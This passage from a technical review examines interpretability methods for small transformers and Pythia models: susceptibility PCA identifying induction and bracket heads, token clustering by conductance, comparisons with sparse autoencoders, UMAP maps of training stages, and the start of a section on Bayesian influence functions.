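| | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All heads alike |
| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated sequences | Induction circuit against the rest |
| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets at one end | Partly the bracket heads |

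The heads are very similar. If every pair of heads in a layer were equally correlated, that correlation would have to be about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1 to produce these shares for PC1.

### The response that all heads share

Baker and colleagues interpret PC1 as a sign that the network has learned to divide text into words, as infants must early in learning a language. The tokens at the two ends of PC1 fit this interpretation, but the pattern need not come from anything the heads do. The baseline from varying all the network's weights at once also affects every column. Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets are often easy to predict from context, so disrupting the whole network may raise the loss on them more than on other tokens, which alone would give them positive values for every head.

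One result counts against this explanation. If easy tokens had high susceptibilities, a token's susceptibility should fall as its loss rises, but Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two for head 0:0. Comparing each token's PC1 score with the average change in its loss during the full walk would show whether the explanation is correct. Until someone does this, PC1 is better evidence about which tokens differ than about what the heads do.

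### The induction circuit

Heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in layer 0 and heads 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1 have positive loadings on PC2. All the others have negative loadings. Baker and colleagues list the five positive heads as the induction circuit, and they conclude that "structural inference finds the induction circuit".

Researchers already knew these roles from other methods. They had identified the previous-token and induction heads by scoring how strongly each head attends to the previous token or to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Wang and colleagues had then used ablation and inspected examples by hand to check these roles and label the other heads. The PCA used none of these labels, but in layer 1 it recovered the known division between two induction heads and six multigram heads.

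The match in layer 0 is less clear. PC2 picks out both previous-token heads, but it groups them with a third head, the current-token head 0:5. In the idealised induction circuit, previous-token heads feed induction heads, and a current-token head has no part. Wang and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand 0:5, and the connections they describe for it run to the multigram heads of layer 1, not to the induction heads. *Embryology of a Language Model*, a follow-up by Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), defines the induction circuit to include the current-token head, so whether 0:5 belongs to the circuit depends partly on the definition used.

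The main new finding was the link to the data. Repeated sequences score negatively on PC2 and word endings score positively. Since a negative susceptibility counts as support, Baker and colleagues infer that the circuit supports repeated sequences while the remaining heads suppress them, and that the roles are reversed for word endings. Such suppression is plausible because earlier studies of other language models found heads that make repetition less likely, including "anti-induction" heads and a copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small.

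But PC2 describes differences from the shared response, so it doesn't determine the sign of any one head's susceptibility. The PCA supports the weaker conclusion that induction heads respond to repeated sequences more negatively than the other heads in their layer do. In patent text, susceptibilities for tokens that complete a repeated sequence tend to be higher than those for all tokens, both for the multigram heads and, to a lesser but still significant extent, for induction head 1:6. Judged by this shift alone, 1:6 would seem to hinder prediction of the sequences it helps to predict.

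### The bracket heads

Five heads have positive loadings on PC3, including all three that Wang and colleagues had labelled as bracket heads (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5). Closing brackets are prominent among the tokens with negative scores. The evidence for the three labels varies in strength. Bracket patterns explained 98% of the predictions that worsened most when 1:5 was ablated, but only 43.2% for 1:3 and 23.4% for 0:7, although inspection by hand found more cases for 0:7.

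"Bracket" also has a broad meaning here. Head 1:3 mostly completes verbal pairs such as "neither … nor". Another head with a positive loading, 1:4, specialises in phrases such as "prevent … from" and in the slashes of web addresses, which Baker and colleagues suggest could count as generalised brackets. The definition is so broad that it is hard to say what would have counted as a failure. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the match is less clear than the one for the induction circuit.

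### Whether such small differences are real

PC2's share of the total variance, less than 2%, is weak evidence that it is noise, because PC1 accounts for so much of that total. Of the variance that remains after PC1 is removed, PC2 accounts for 39% in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1. If that remainder were spread evenly over the seven other directions, each would have 14%. PC2 is well above that level, while PC3 is close to it, with 16% in layer 0 and 13% in layer 1.

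Baker and colleagues repeated the PCA on ten fresh samples of 20,000 tokens per dataset, and the loadings hardly changed, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of tokens. But this check can't detect noise from the sampler. A head's susceptibilities to all tokens are estimated from the same few draws of its weights, so an unlucky set of draws distorts all of them, and adding tokens doesn't average the distortion away.

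Repeating the measurement on other networks is a better check, because each network needs new random walks. Baker and colleagues used three more networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The heads with each role are in different places:

| Network | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
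| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

They report that the circuit's heads were the ones with positive loadings on PC2 in all four networks. The eight heads in layer 1 can be divided into two groups in 127 ways. If every division were equally likely, the chance of separating the known induction heads from the rest in all four networks would be about 1 in 260 million. The divisions are not equally likely, but no reasonable adjustment would make chance a good explanation. The four networks share an architecture, a dataset and sampler settings, so the result could still depend on any of these.

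A separate analysis followed the network through training, using a matrix in which each row held the whole-dataset susceptibilities of all 16 heads for one dataset at one of 29 checkpoints. PC1 explained 85.78% of the variance, PC2 10.76% and PC3 1.63%. PC2 had a strong positive loading on head 0:1 and negative loadings on the six multigram heads of layer 1, so it again separated those six heads from the induction heads.

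PC2's larger share offers only limited reassurance, because this matrix also includes changes during training. The analysis also doesn't reproduce the five-head circuit. The two induction heads load together on PC3, but with the opposite sign to the current-token head 0:5. The analysis is therefore good additional evidence for the division within layer 1, but it provides no evidence that the five heads form one unit.

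The original PCA couldn't show such a unit directly either, because it treated the two layers separately. When *Embryology of a Language Model* put all 16 heads in one matrix, PC1 accounted for 95.19% of the variance. PC2 mainly separated the layers, with broadly positive loadings in layer 0 and negative loadings in layer 1. The previous-token and current-token heads had the highest PC2 loadings in layer 0, and the induction heads had the least negative ones in layer 1. The same pattern appeared in the other three networks.

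Someone who did not know about the induction circuit would probably have grouped these heads by layer. The circuit's heads stand out within each layer, and in the separate analyses they stand out on the same kinds of token. This is evidence that they belong together, but a researcher has to combine the two findings to identify the group. A more direct test would be to reweight the training data along PC2 and see whether the circuit develops differently.

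### Comparison with switching heads off

The negligible correlations that Baker and colleagues found between per-token susceptibilities and ablation effects come from only two heads, 0:0 and 1:2. In their example from a legal text, the susceptibilities of head 1:4 are visibly positive on repeated sequences, but neither the effects of ablating the head nor the original losses show such a pattern.

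The evidence that susceptibilities are more than noise comes from the PCA. Their negligible correlation with ablation effects doesn't by itself show that they contain useful new information, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated.

The correlation may also be low for a simple arithmetic reason. An ablation effect is specific to one head, whereas nearly all the variance in a head's susceptibilities is common to the whole layer. In layer 1, PC1 accounts for all but 0.86% of the variance. If ablation effects matched that remainder perfectly and were unrelated to the shared response, their correlation with a typical head's raw susceptibilities would still be only √0.0086, or about 0.09 (about 0.22 in layer 0). A scatter plot of raw values could therefore hide complete agreement about what distinguishes one head from another. A fairer comparison would remove PC1 first. It would also include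 the induction heads, whose ablation is known to harm the prediction of repeated sequences, because both heads in the published comparison are multigram heads.

Self-repair is another possible cause. In a 2023 study that Baker and colleagues cite, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that later layers of a language model can counteract the ablation of an earlier part. When this happens, the measured effect understates what the part normally does. Small variations of the weights might still reveal that contribution. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda have questioned whether "repair" is the right description, because an ablated model has to work with internal signals unlike any that occurred in training. On either view, the effect of an ablation depends on how the rest of the network reacts as well as on what the missing part does.

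Compensation by other heads can't explain the whole mismatch in the small transformer. Heads in layer 1 could compensate for the loss of head 0:0, which is in the first layer. But head 1:2 is in the last layer, and heads in the same layer work in parallel, so no other head can compensate for its loss. Only a final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream, comes between its output and the prediction. The correlation for 1:2 was still negligible.

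The effects of weight variations and ablations are probably related, too. In the same small transformer, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen text. Ranking the heads by the resulting rise in loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by refined LLC. Ji and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.64 between LLC estimates and ablation effects across the 144 parts of Pythia-1B on strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. They also measured how sharply the predictions change when a part's output is scaled slightly up or down. During training, this measure rose and fell almost exactly in step with the effect of removing the part completely, with a partial rank correlation of 0.97 between successive changes. So a small variation and a full ablation can agree despite their difference in size.

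Those studies compare how much each part matters on average. A per-token susceptibility, however, is relative to other tokens and includes the baseline from varying the whole network, so it can differ from an ablation effect even when both are accurate. A strongly negative susceptibility does not necessarily mean that removing the head will worsen the model's prediction of that token. Ablation is still more direct evidence of what a head contributes to a particular prediction, despite its problems.

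### One token with two uses

Baker and colleagues call a token bimodal when its susceptibilities fall into two separate clusters depending on the context. For head 0:0, the token "to" is bimodal in scientific papers. Its susceptibilities have one peak above zero, where it is the English word, and another below zero, where it is part of a LaTeX command such as "\to", which prints an arrow. The token also has two peaks in computer code, and the positive one again comes from ordinary English sentences.

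For head 1:7, the susceptibilities of slash tokens form two clusters, both on the technology forum and in the emails of the energy company Enron. In the emails, slashes in web addresses again form the positive cluster. The second cluster is much larger than the positive one and lies closer to zero than its counterpart on the forum. It includes slashes in dates and slashes that separate names from departments in the company's internal addresses.

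The two clusters, which match the two meanings of "to", appear without any labels for the contexts. They show that a susceptibility depends on how a token is used in context, not only on which token it is. They are weaker evidence about head 0:0 in particular, because the heads of layer 0 share about 95% of their variance and the same two clusters probably appear for most of them.

Differences between heads can be a matter of degree. Baker and colleagues investigated why head 0:1 has an unusually negative susceptibility to computer code. In a sample of 163,000 tokens of code, the negative susceptibilities of 0:1 added up to about 60,000 more in magnitude than those of 0:0. Spaces made up 43,000 of the tokens, and their average susceptibility was −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0, which accounts for about 17,000 of the gap. Both heads respond to spaces in the same direction, but 0:1 responds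 more strongly, which partly explains why it stands out on code.

### Attention heads as the units of analysis

All of these results describe the network in terms of attention heads, because Baker and colleagues chose the heads as components before measuring anything. But most of the network's roughly 3 million weights are in the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token. With 5,000 tokens and vectors of 256 numbers, each matrix has 1.28 million weights. Transformers can use these two matrices alone to predict which token commonly follows another. The method could treat them as components too, but the published susceptibility matrices have no columns for them.

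The boundaries between heads may also not match the boundaries between mechanisms. Head 1:3, for example, completes superlatives, questions and "neither … nor", and supplies the full stops in abbreviations such as "N.A.S.A.". Its column combines its responses to all of these. A mechanism can also be spread across several heads. Suppose a layer has one mechanism for brackets and another for dates, each split evenly between heads A and B. The two heads would have identical columns, so PCA would show a single group even though the layer contains two unrelated mechanisms.

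In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, derive the parts from the weights instead. They write each weight matrix as a small remainder plus a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. A second neural network estimates how necessary each of these pieces is at each position in a text. Training favours pieces that are rarely necessary. It also requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same when the unnecessary pieces are switched off, wholly or partly, in any combination. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to disrupt the predictions as much as possible.

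The method produced 9,972 active pieces when applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and six heads per layer. On average, only 205 of them, or 2.1%, were necessary at any one position. Many have a recognisable role. For example, in the second attention layer, one piece responds to forms of the verb "to be" and another to words that often precede them, such as "there" and "it". Most of the pieces that determine where the heads attend have weights in every head of the layer. If the computations are distributed across heads in this way, a response matrix with one column per head can't separate them, however accurate its entries are.

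Braun and colleagues regard the spread of the weights as only indirect evidence of distributed computation. Their method lets every piece extend over all the heads of a layer without penalty, so some spread is unsurprising. The decomposition is also imperfect. When they kept only the pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5, the loss rose from 2.71 to 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% of its training. The predictions withstood a search of about 20 steps for a damaging combination of pieces to switch off, but not a search of 160 steps. Like the groups of heads, the pieces are therefore hypotheses about the network's parts, although each piece has at least passed some tests by intervention.

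The two approaches could be combined. Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix, so researchers still have to find out which pieces work together across matrices and layers. A response matrix with one column per piece might show this, but the amount of computation is an obstacle. Every component needs its own random walk, so replacing the 24 heads of that model with its 9,972 active pieces would require more than 400 times as many walks.

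## Clusters of tokens and how they form during training

The study of the small transformer looked for groups of attention heads, which are the columns of the response matrix. The rows, which correspond to tokens, can also form groups. Tokens with similar susceptibilities for every component lie close together in a space with one axis per component, and a crowded region is a cluster. *Towards Spectroscopy* (ICML 2026) searches for such clusters in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights from the same family as Pythia-1B.

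The researchers sampled 60,000 tokens, each with its context, from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, which gave a matrix with 780,000 rows and 32 columns. The paper calls the components attention heads, but it reports 410 of them for Pythia-410M, which has only 384 heads. Adding one MLP for each of the model's 24 layers, plus the embedding and unembedding matrices, gives 410, and the same sum gives 32 for Pythia-14M. The susceptibility matrices therefore probably have columns for parts that the analysis of the small transformer left out.

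### Finding clusters with random walks

The procedure begins by standardising each column and subtracting each row's mean. It then builds a graph in which every token is a node with links to its 45 nearest neighbours. The link between rows a and b has the weight

w(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / (σ_a σ_b) )

where σ_a is the distance from a to its 45th-nearest neighbour. Since σ is larger where tokens are sparse, neighbours in sparse regions still have substantial links.

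A good cluster has strong links inside it and weak links to everything else. Conductance measures this for a set of nodes S:

Cond(S) = w(S, S̄) / min( vol(S), vol(S̄) )

The numerator is the total weight of the links between S and the remaining nodes, S̄. A node's degree is the total weight of its links, and vol(S) is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in S. Conductance is close to 0 for a nearly isolated set and 1 for a small set with no internal links.

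There are too many possible subsets of the 780,000 nodes to check, so the algorithm grows sets around randomly chosen starting nodes. It models a random walk that follows the links, prefers heavier ones, and jumps back to the starting node with a fixed probability at each step. The share of time the walk spends at a node is that node's personalised PageRank. The algorithm adds nodes in descending order of this share and looks for the set with the lowest conductance.

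Suppose nodes A, B and C have links of weight 1 to one another, nodes D, E and F do too, and a link of weight 0.5 joins C to D. If the walk starts at A and jumps back with probability 0.2, the order is A, C, B, D, and then E and F, which tie:

| Set | Weight of links leaving | Smaller volume | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.08 |
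| A, C, B, D | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| A, C, B, D, E | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The lowest value picks out the triangle that contains A.

For Pythia-14M, the probability of jumping back is 0.001, and the calculation ignores nodes with a tiny PageRank, which leaves about 10,000 nodes per starting point. If the best set contains more than 99% of these nodes, the algorithm treats the region as part of the dense main body of tokens and rejects it. It also rejects sets of fewer than 20 tokens, and accepts any other set. After each attempt, it removes the tokens it has dealt with from the pool of starting points, and it stops when less than 0.1% of the pool remains. Early attempts mostly remove tokens in the main body, and later ones find the smaller groups around it.

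The paper mentions a conductance threshold among its settings, but the algorithm as listed has none, so a cluster is the best-separated set around some starting token but may not be well separated. The listed algorithm can also put tokens from an earlier cluster into a later one, although the researchers describe each token as belonging to exactly one cluster. They report that reasonable changes to the settings gave similar results.

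### What the clusters contain

The algorithm found 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each. If the clusters don't overlap, they cover about 64% of the sample. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote a label for each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand.

Many clusters separate different uses of the same token:

| Token | Uses in separate clusters |
|---|---|
| Asterisk | Multiplication; italics in formatted text |
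| Full stop | Decimal point; end of a sentence |
| Slash | Fraction; date; file path or web address |
| Opening bracket | Function, as in f(x); multiple-choice option, as in (a) |
| Dollar sign | Start of a formula in LaTeX; end of a formula |
| 00 | Minutes in a time of day; part of a hexadecimal number |

Other clusters contain different tokens. One contains the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign, and another contains the exponents 4 to 7. There are clusters for "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, for months and seasons, and for enclitics, the shortened endings in "I'm" and "I've". Others consist of fixed phrases, such as "United States" and "based on". The clusters range in size from 60 tokens (dashes) to 7,071 (prepositions).

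To check the labels, the researchers drew 30 random examples from each of twelve clusters and judged whether they fitted the cluster's theme. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the clear cases fitted. The lowest score was 15 out of 27, for a large cluster of capital letters in names. The researchers chose only some of the twelve clusters at random, but all of those scored above 90%. A cluster can easily score high when it consists almost entirely of one token, like the cluster for "be" in "to be", which scored 29 out of 30. A sample of "be" tokens from the whole Pile would be a useful comparison.

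The 510 clusters also represent fewer than 510 distinct patterns. Three clusters on the paper's list consist of "and" after commas or list items, and two consist of the exponentiation operator after variables. The algorithm can split one pattern into several clusters, so the number of clusters depends partly on how the tokens happen to be spread out.

Tokens from some clusters often follow one another in a text. In HTML, the language of web pages, separate clusters contain the angle bracket that opens a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the bracket that ends it. More clusters cover the corresponding closing tag. The researchers call two clusters linked if tokens from one often appear earlier in the context of tokens from the other. They describe similar sequences in computer code, from "if (" through an opening brace to indented lines, and in algebra problems, from "Let" or "Suppose"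 through "Calculate" to an answer such as "True".

These links describe the text, since HTML has this order whether or not any network has learned it. The researchers did not measure how strong the links are, but they suggest that linked patterns in the data produce interacting structure in the model. Testing that would require an intervention, such as disrupting the components that respond most to opening tags and checking whether predictions of closing tags worsen more than other predictions.

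### The same clusters in larger models

The researchers also tested whether the 510 groups are still clusters in larger Pythia models. They kept the same sets of tokens, built a new graph from each larger model's susceptibilities, and recalculated the conductance. The conductance was well below 1 in every model from 31 million to 1.4 billion weights, whereas it was about 1 for random sets of tokens.

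Random sets are a very weak baseline. A random set of 1,000 tokens contains 0.13% of the sample, so almost all its links lead outside. Nearly any shared property would lower the conductance, even being the same token. A more demanding comparison would use random sets with the same mixture of next tokens as each cluster. The Pythia models also share a tokeniser and training data. The result suggests that larger models respond to the same regularities in the text, but not that they use similar internal parts to do so.

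Searching for new clusters in each model gave less consistent results:

| Weights in the model | Clusters found | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

Almost all the clusters in the larger models had a recognisable theme, but most of the themes had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the decline probably comes more from the measurement than from the models. The researchers suggest that, in addition to the difficulty of sampling, distances become noisier with more components and responses to many patterns at once may blur the clusters.

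### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network used to look for patterns in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In Pythia-70M, the residual stream at each position is a vector of 512 numbers. An SAE converts this vector into 32,768 numbers, nearly all of them zero, and is trained to reconstruct the original vector from the nonzero ones. Each of the 32,768 numbers is called a feature, and many features are active only on text with a recognisable theme.

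No trained SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so *Towards Spectroscopy* uses SAEs for three middle layers of Pythia-70M. The researchers took up to 30 examples from each cluster and ran Pythia-70M on about 60 tokens of text around each one. They counted a feature as active on the cluster's token if its value there was at least 0.1 and among the top tenth of its values in that text. A feature matched a cluster if it was active in at least 80% of the examples.

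By this definition, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. For a cluster of opening brackets after function names in algebra problems, the matching feature was active in 93.3% of the examples, compared with 4.3% of tokens from 20 other randomly chosen clusters. For almost all the matches, the feature was active in less than 5% of the comparison tokens.

Chance can't explain these results, even with almost 100,000 features to choose from, because an unrelated feature would be active in only about a tenth of the examples. But a feature that responds to a particular token in any context would match every cluster made up of that token, and all three "and" clusters do match the same feature. The comparison with random clusters can't rule this out, because most random clusters contain other tokens. Comparing the feature's activity on the cluster with its activity on the same token elsewhere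 would show how much of the match depends on context.

The two measurements also differ in timing. A susceptibility concerns the model's prediction of a token, which it makes before reading that token. The researchers measured SAE features at the token's own position, where the residual stream already contains its identity. The agreement may therefore partly reflect which token is present rather than how the model predicted it.

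Some clusters in the unmatched half may reflect noise, or structure that Pythia-70M lacks. Others may be too broad for a single feature. Many clusters that combine several words, such as auxiliary verbs or prepositions after passive phrases, have no match, possibly because separate features cover the individual words and none reaches 80%. Relevant features could also be in layers that the researchers did not examine.

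SAEs are an unstable standard for comparison because retraining one can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data with different random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. A second SAE for Pythia-70M might therefore match a different selection of clusters. The unmatched clusters could also include structure that SAEs miss. That would be the most interesting possibility, but the comparison can't distinguish it from the others.

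Murfet, one of the paper's co-authors, expects the two approaches to inform each other. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, he said he was more enthusiastic than most about SAEs, but objected that no mathematical foundation connects them to generalisation, meaning how a model behaves on new data.

### Whether the clusters describe the network or the text

Susceptibilities depend on both the network and the text, so a cluster might form mainly because its tokens occur in similar surroundings. Different uses of the same token fall into separate clusters, so the token's identity alone can't explain the clustering. The token and the few before it could still explain it, since they are enough to distinguish an exponent from a digit in a date.

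The choice of text affects which clusters are found. At least 14 of the first 60 clusters on the list have labels that mention a dataset of machine-generated mathematics problems, although that dataset supplied only one thirteenth of the tokens. The problems repeat a few rigid templates, so many tokens appear in nearly identical contexts. A sample with fewer of these problems would probably yield a different list of clusters for the same network.

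The main control in *Towards Spectroscopy* keeps the trained network but sets nβ to zero, which removes the loss from the local posterior, so the weights vary by random noise of equal size in every direction. This control produced 288 clusters, with an average of 567 tokens. The first principal component accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 71% in the original data, so the components were harder to tell apart. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The paper reports no control with an untrained network, plain token embeddings or shuffled text.

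This is good evidence that the loss shapes the clusters, especially because the control clusters would cover only about 21% of the sample even if none overlapped. However, the pull towards the trained weights stayed the same, so the noise moved the weights much further than the original posterior did in directions where the loss is steep, which may explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison would use smaller noise that raised the average loss by the same amount as the original sampling. The control also doesn't show whether the clusters depend on training, since both versions use trained weights.

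Results for SAEs show why an untrained network would be a valuable control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions with randomised weights. A language model described each feature, then predicted from the description where the feature would be active. In many settings, the predictions were about as accurate for the randomised models as for the trained ones, though the gap was larger for small models such as Pythia-70M. Recognisable themes can therefore come from the text and the architecture, even if the model has learned nothing.

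Heap and colleagues found that features of randomised models tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider variety. The variety of tokens in a cluster may therefore be better evidence of learning than whether the cluster has a theme. In Pythia-14M, the average token entropy of a cluster was 1.23, compared with 0.94 in the noise control. An entropy of 1.23 corresponds to about two to three and a half equally common tokens, depending on the base of the logarithm, so clusters that combine many words are the exception.

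It would also be useful to compare the susceptibility clusters with clusters of the activations themselves. *stefanhex s shortform* reports an informal test in which ordinary clusters of activations also seemed, at a quick look, to have a single theme each. If these clusters contained the same groups as the susceptibility clusters, sampling weights, which takes much more compute, would add little to the description of the tokens.

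It is also unclear whether repeating the sampling with new random numbers would produce the same clusters. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that the susceptibility framework doesn't address whether responses are reproducible. Truong studied a different kind of response, the effect of temporarily changing an optimiser setting on a small transformer learning arithmetic. Repeated continuations from one checkpoint gave similar responses, while responses from different checkpoints differed much more.

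Fifteen measurements of the network's internals helped predict those responses within a training run. But when Truong used distances between the measurements to pair checkpoints from different runs that should respond alike, the apparent 16.1% improvement was no better than many placebo results. Measurements can contain useful information even when the distances between them are misleading. Clustering relies entirely on distances, so it could miss real structure in the susceptibilities or give weight to differences that don't matter.

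### Why a cluster of tokens is not a module

Even a perfectly reliable cluster of tokens needn't correspond to a module, because a cluster is a group of rows (tokens) in the susceptibility matrix and a module is a group of columns (components). Suppose a network has two components, and three kinds of token have susceptibilities near (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, 1). The tokens form three clear clusters, but both components respond to all three kinds. Pythia-14M has 510 clusters and 32 components, so the clusters can't each have their own components.

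The researchers interpret a cluster as a sign that the network has specialised internal structure for a pattern. The theory of modes gives this some support, but a response to a pattern can be spread over every component. To establish that clusters correspond to modules, researchers would have to find components that respond strongly to some clusters and weakly to others, then show that disrupting those components mainly harms predictions in the clusters they respond to strongly.

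### Watching the tokens separate

*Embryology of a Language Model* tracks how the arrangement of tokens changes during training. Wang and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 260,000 tokens at several checkpoints of the same small two-layer transformer. They compare tokens to the cells of an embryo, and each token's 16 susceptibilities to the activity of a cell's genes. To visualize these 16 dimensions, they used UMAP, a method biologists often use to draw maps of cells.

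UMAP starts from a weighted nearest-neighbour graph, much like the clustering algorithm. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* explains that UMAP then moves the points in a few dimensions until their neighbour relations resemble the original ones as closely as possible. Wang and colleagues used 45 neighbours per token and coloured the points by token type, such as word endings, numbers or repeated sequences.

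At the end of training, the points form a long, thin shape that the researchers call the "rainbow serpent". Its length follows the first principal component, which is the response that the heads share. Its width follows the second, with repeated sequences along one side and word endings along the other.

Earlier work had divided this network's training into five stages, based on turning points in its LLC:

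- In stage 1, up to step 900, it learns common pairs of tokens.
- In stage 2, it learns longer sequences, including ones with gaps.
- In stage 3, up to about step 9,000, the previous-token heads begin to form.
- In stage 4, up to step 17,500, the induction heads begin to form.
- The main change in stage 5, which lasts until training ends at step 50,000, is unknown.

At step 900, the types of token were still largely mixed. Their average susceptibilities changed quickly over the next two stages, but the bands of colour appeared only during stage 4. The sampled text and the method were the same at every checkpoint, so the change must come from the weights. This shows that the text alone doesn't produce the final arrangement, which partly makes up for the missing control with an untrained network, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true for Pythia-14M. The maps were made without subtracting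 row means, and the shared response accounted for 98.81% of the variance at step 900, so it may have hidden small groups that already existed.

The formation of the induction circuit was the clearest to see in the susceptibilities. The average susceptibility for repeated sequences rose slowly from around step 2,000, then rapidly before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance among these tokens grew from 2.3% to 6.4%, and the shape became visibly thicker. Two older measurements show similar timing. The attention patterns typical of induction heads developed mostly in stage 4, while the connection from the previous-token heads to the induction heads strengthened gradually from about step 2,000.

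The older measurements don't use susceptibilities, so this agreement is independent evidence that susceptibilities can identify when a known circuit forms. However, the researchers already knew when to look and which tokens to colour. Using the maps to discover something new would be a stronger test.

### The spacing fin

Wang and colleagues' candidate is the "spacing fin", a projection from the main body that contains spaces, line breaks and similar tokens. Each token in the fin follows a run of other spacing tokens, and tokens further out tend to follow longer runs, some of them hundreds of tokens long. By step 9,000 the fin's tokens had formed a separate island, which later rejoined the body at one end and then at the other. The researchers infer that the network has developed structure for distinguishing and counting spacing tokens, possibly spread across many heads, but they cannot explain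 how it works.

The average susceptibilities of the heads also change with the length of the run, so the dependence on length is not just an effect of the map. The model may be counting spaces, but a longer run may also make another space easier to predict, and susceptibilities could depend on the model's confidence rather than on a count. Comparing spaces that the model predicts equally well after short and long runs would help separate the two explanations.

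The fin's size on the map is harder to interpret. The fin isn't visible in the first three principal components, where its tokens form a dense clump, and the remaining components account for only 1.6% of the variance. The researchers note that UMAP tends to draw dense and sparse regions at about equal density, so it may have spread a tight group into a large fin. The tokeniser also affects the structure. The small transformer's tokeniser usually splits indentation into single spaces, whereas the Pythia tokeniser has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. In Pythia-14M, the corresponding structure appears as separate clusters for indentations of four and eight spaces.

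### Agreement between runs and the limits of UMAP

Wang and colleagues made the same maps for the other three copies of the network, trained from different random seeds. The types of token ended up in similar places, and all four networks developed a fin. The fin's tokens broke away from the body in two of the networks but not in the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

The researchers suggest that architecture and data determine a common "body plan", which would explain why the four networks produce similar maps of tokens. The similarity is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run, but it is less surprising than it seems. Reordering the columns of the matrix doesn't change the distances between tokens, so two networks will produce the same map even if different heads have the same roles. All four networks also shared the same text, so we would expect similar maps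 if the text largely determined the arrangement.

Biologists disagree about how much anyone can read from such maps. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, show that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes severe distortion, and they consider the resulting pictures counterproductive for exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that the maps lose distances but can still preserve useful information about neighbours and classes. The maps can also exaggerate differences between clusters and show trajectories that don't exist (*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*), and two runs of UMAP with the same settings can produce different artefacts (*Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, 2025).

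As precautions, Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, tried different minimum distances between points, and dismissed anything that didn't appear in every version. They also measured variance as evidence of the thickening. These checks make the separation of token types credible, and that separation is the kind of information Lause and colleagues defend.

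It is less certain that the fin rejoins the body. Whether two groups touch on a UMAP plot depends on a few links between them and on how the algorithm balances competing constraints on where to place points. Measuring the conductance of the fin's tokens at each checkpoint would show directly whether they had become less isolated. The later work on Pythia-14M follows this approach, using UMAP only for illustration and taking its clusters from the original graph.

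## How training examples influence one another

Every grouping of tokens so far has depended on how the network was divided into components, because two tokens counted as similar only if the chosen components responded to them alike. Researchers can avoid choosing components by using the loss on a single example as the observable. The matrix then relates examples to each other, and an example can be an image, a text or one token in its context.

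### The loss on one example as the observable

Let ℓ_i and ℓ_j be the losses on examples i and j. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is the rate at which the posterior average of ℓ_j changes as example i receives more weight in the training data. Apart from a constant factor, it equals

BIF(i, j) = −Cov[ℓ_i, ℓ_j]

A negative value means that extra weight on i lowers the loss on j, so i helps the network with j. Statisticians had already used this quantity for Bayesian models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to single trained networks by computing the covariance under the local posterior. One SGLD walk is enough to compute the whole table, whereas a response matrix needs a separate walk for every component.

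*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) introduced the loss kernel, which is the same covariance without the minus sign. The BIF usually measures how training examples influence test examples, while the loss kernel treats all examples alike, including ones the network wasn't trained on. Researchers often divide either measure by the standard deviations of the two losses, which gives a correlation between −1 and 1 and keeps examples with highly variable losses from dominating the table.

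Elliott and Murfet define a third version, the influence matrix:

| Quantity | Formula | Posterior in the definition |
|---|---|---|
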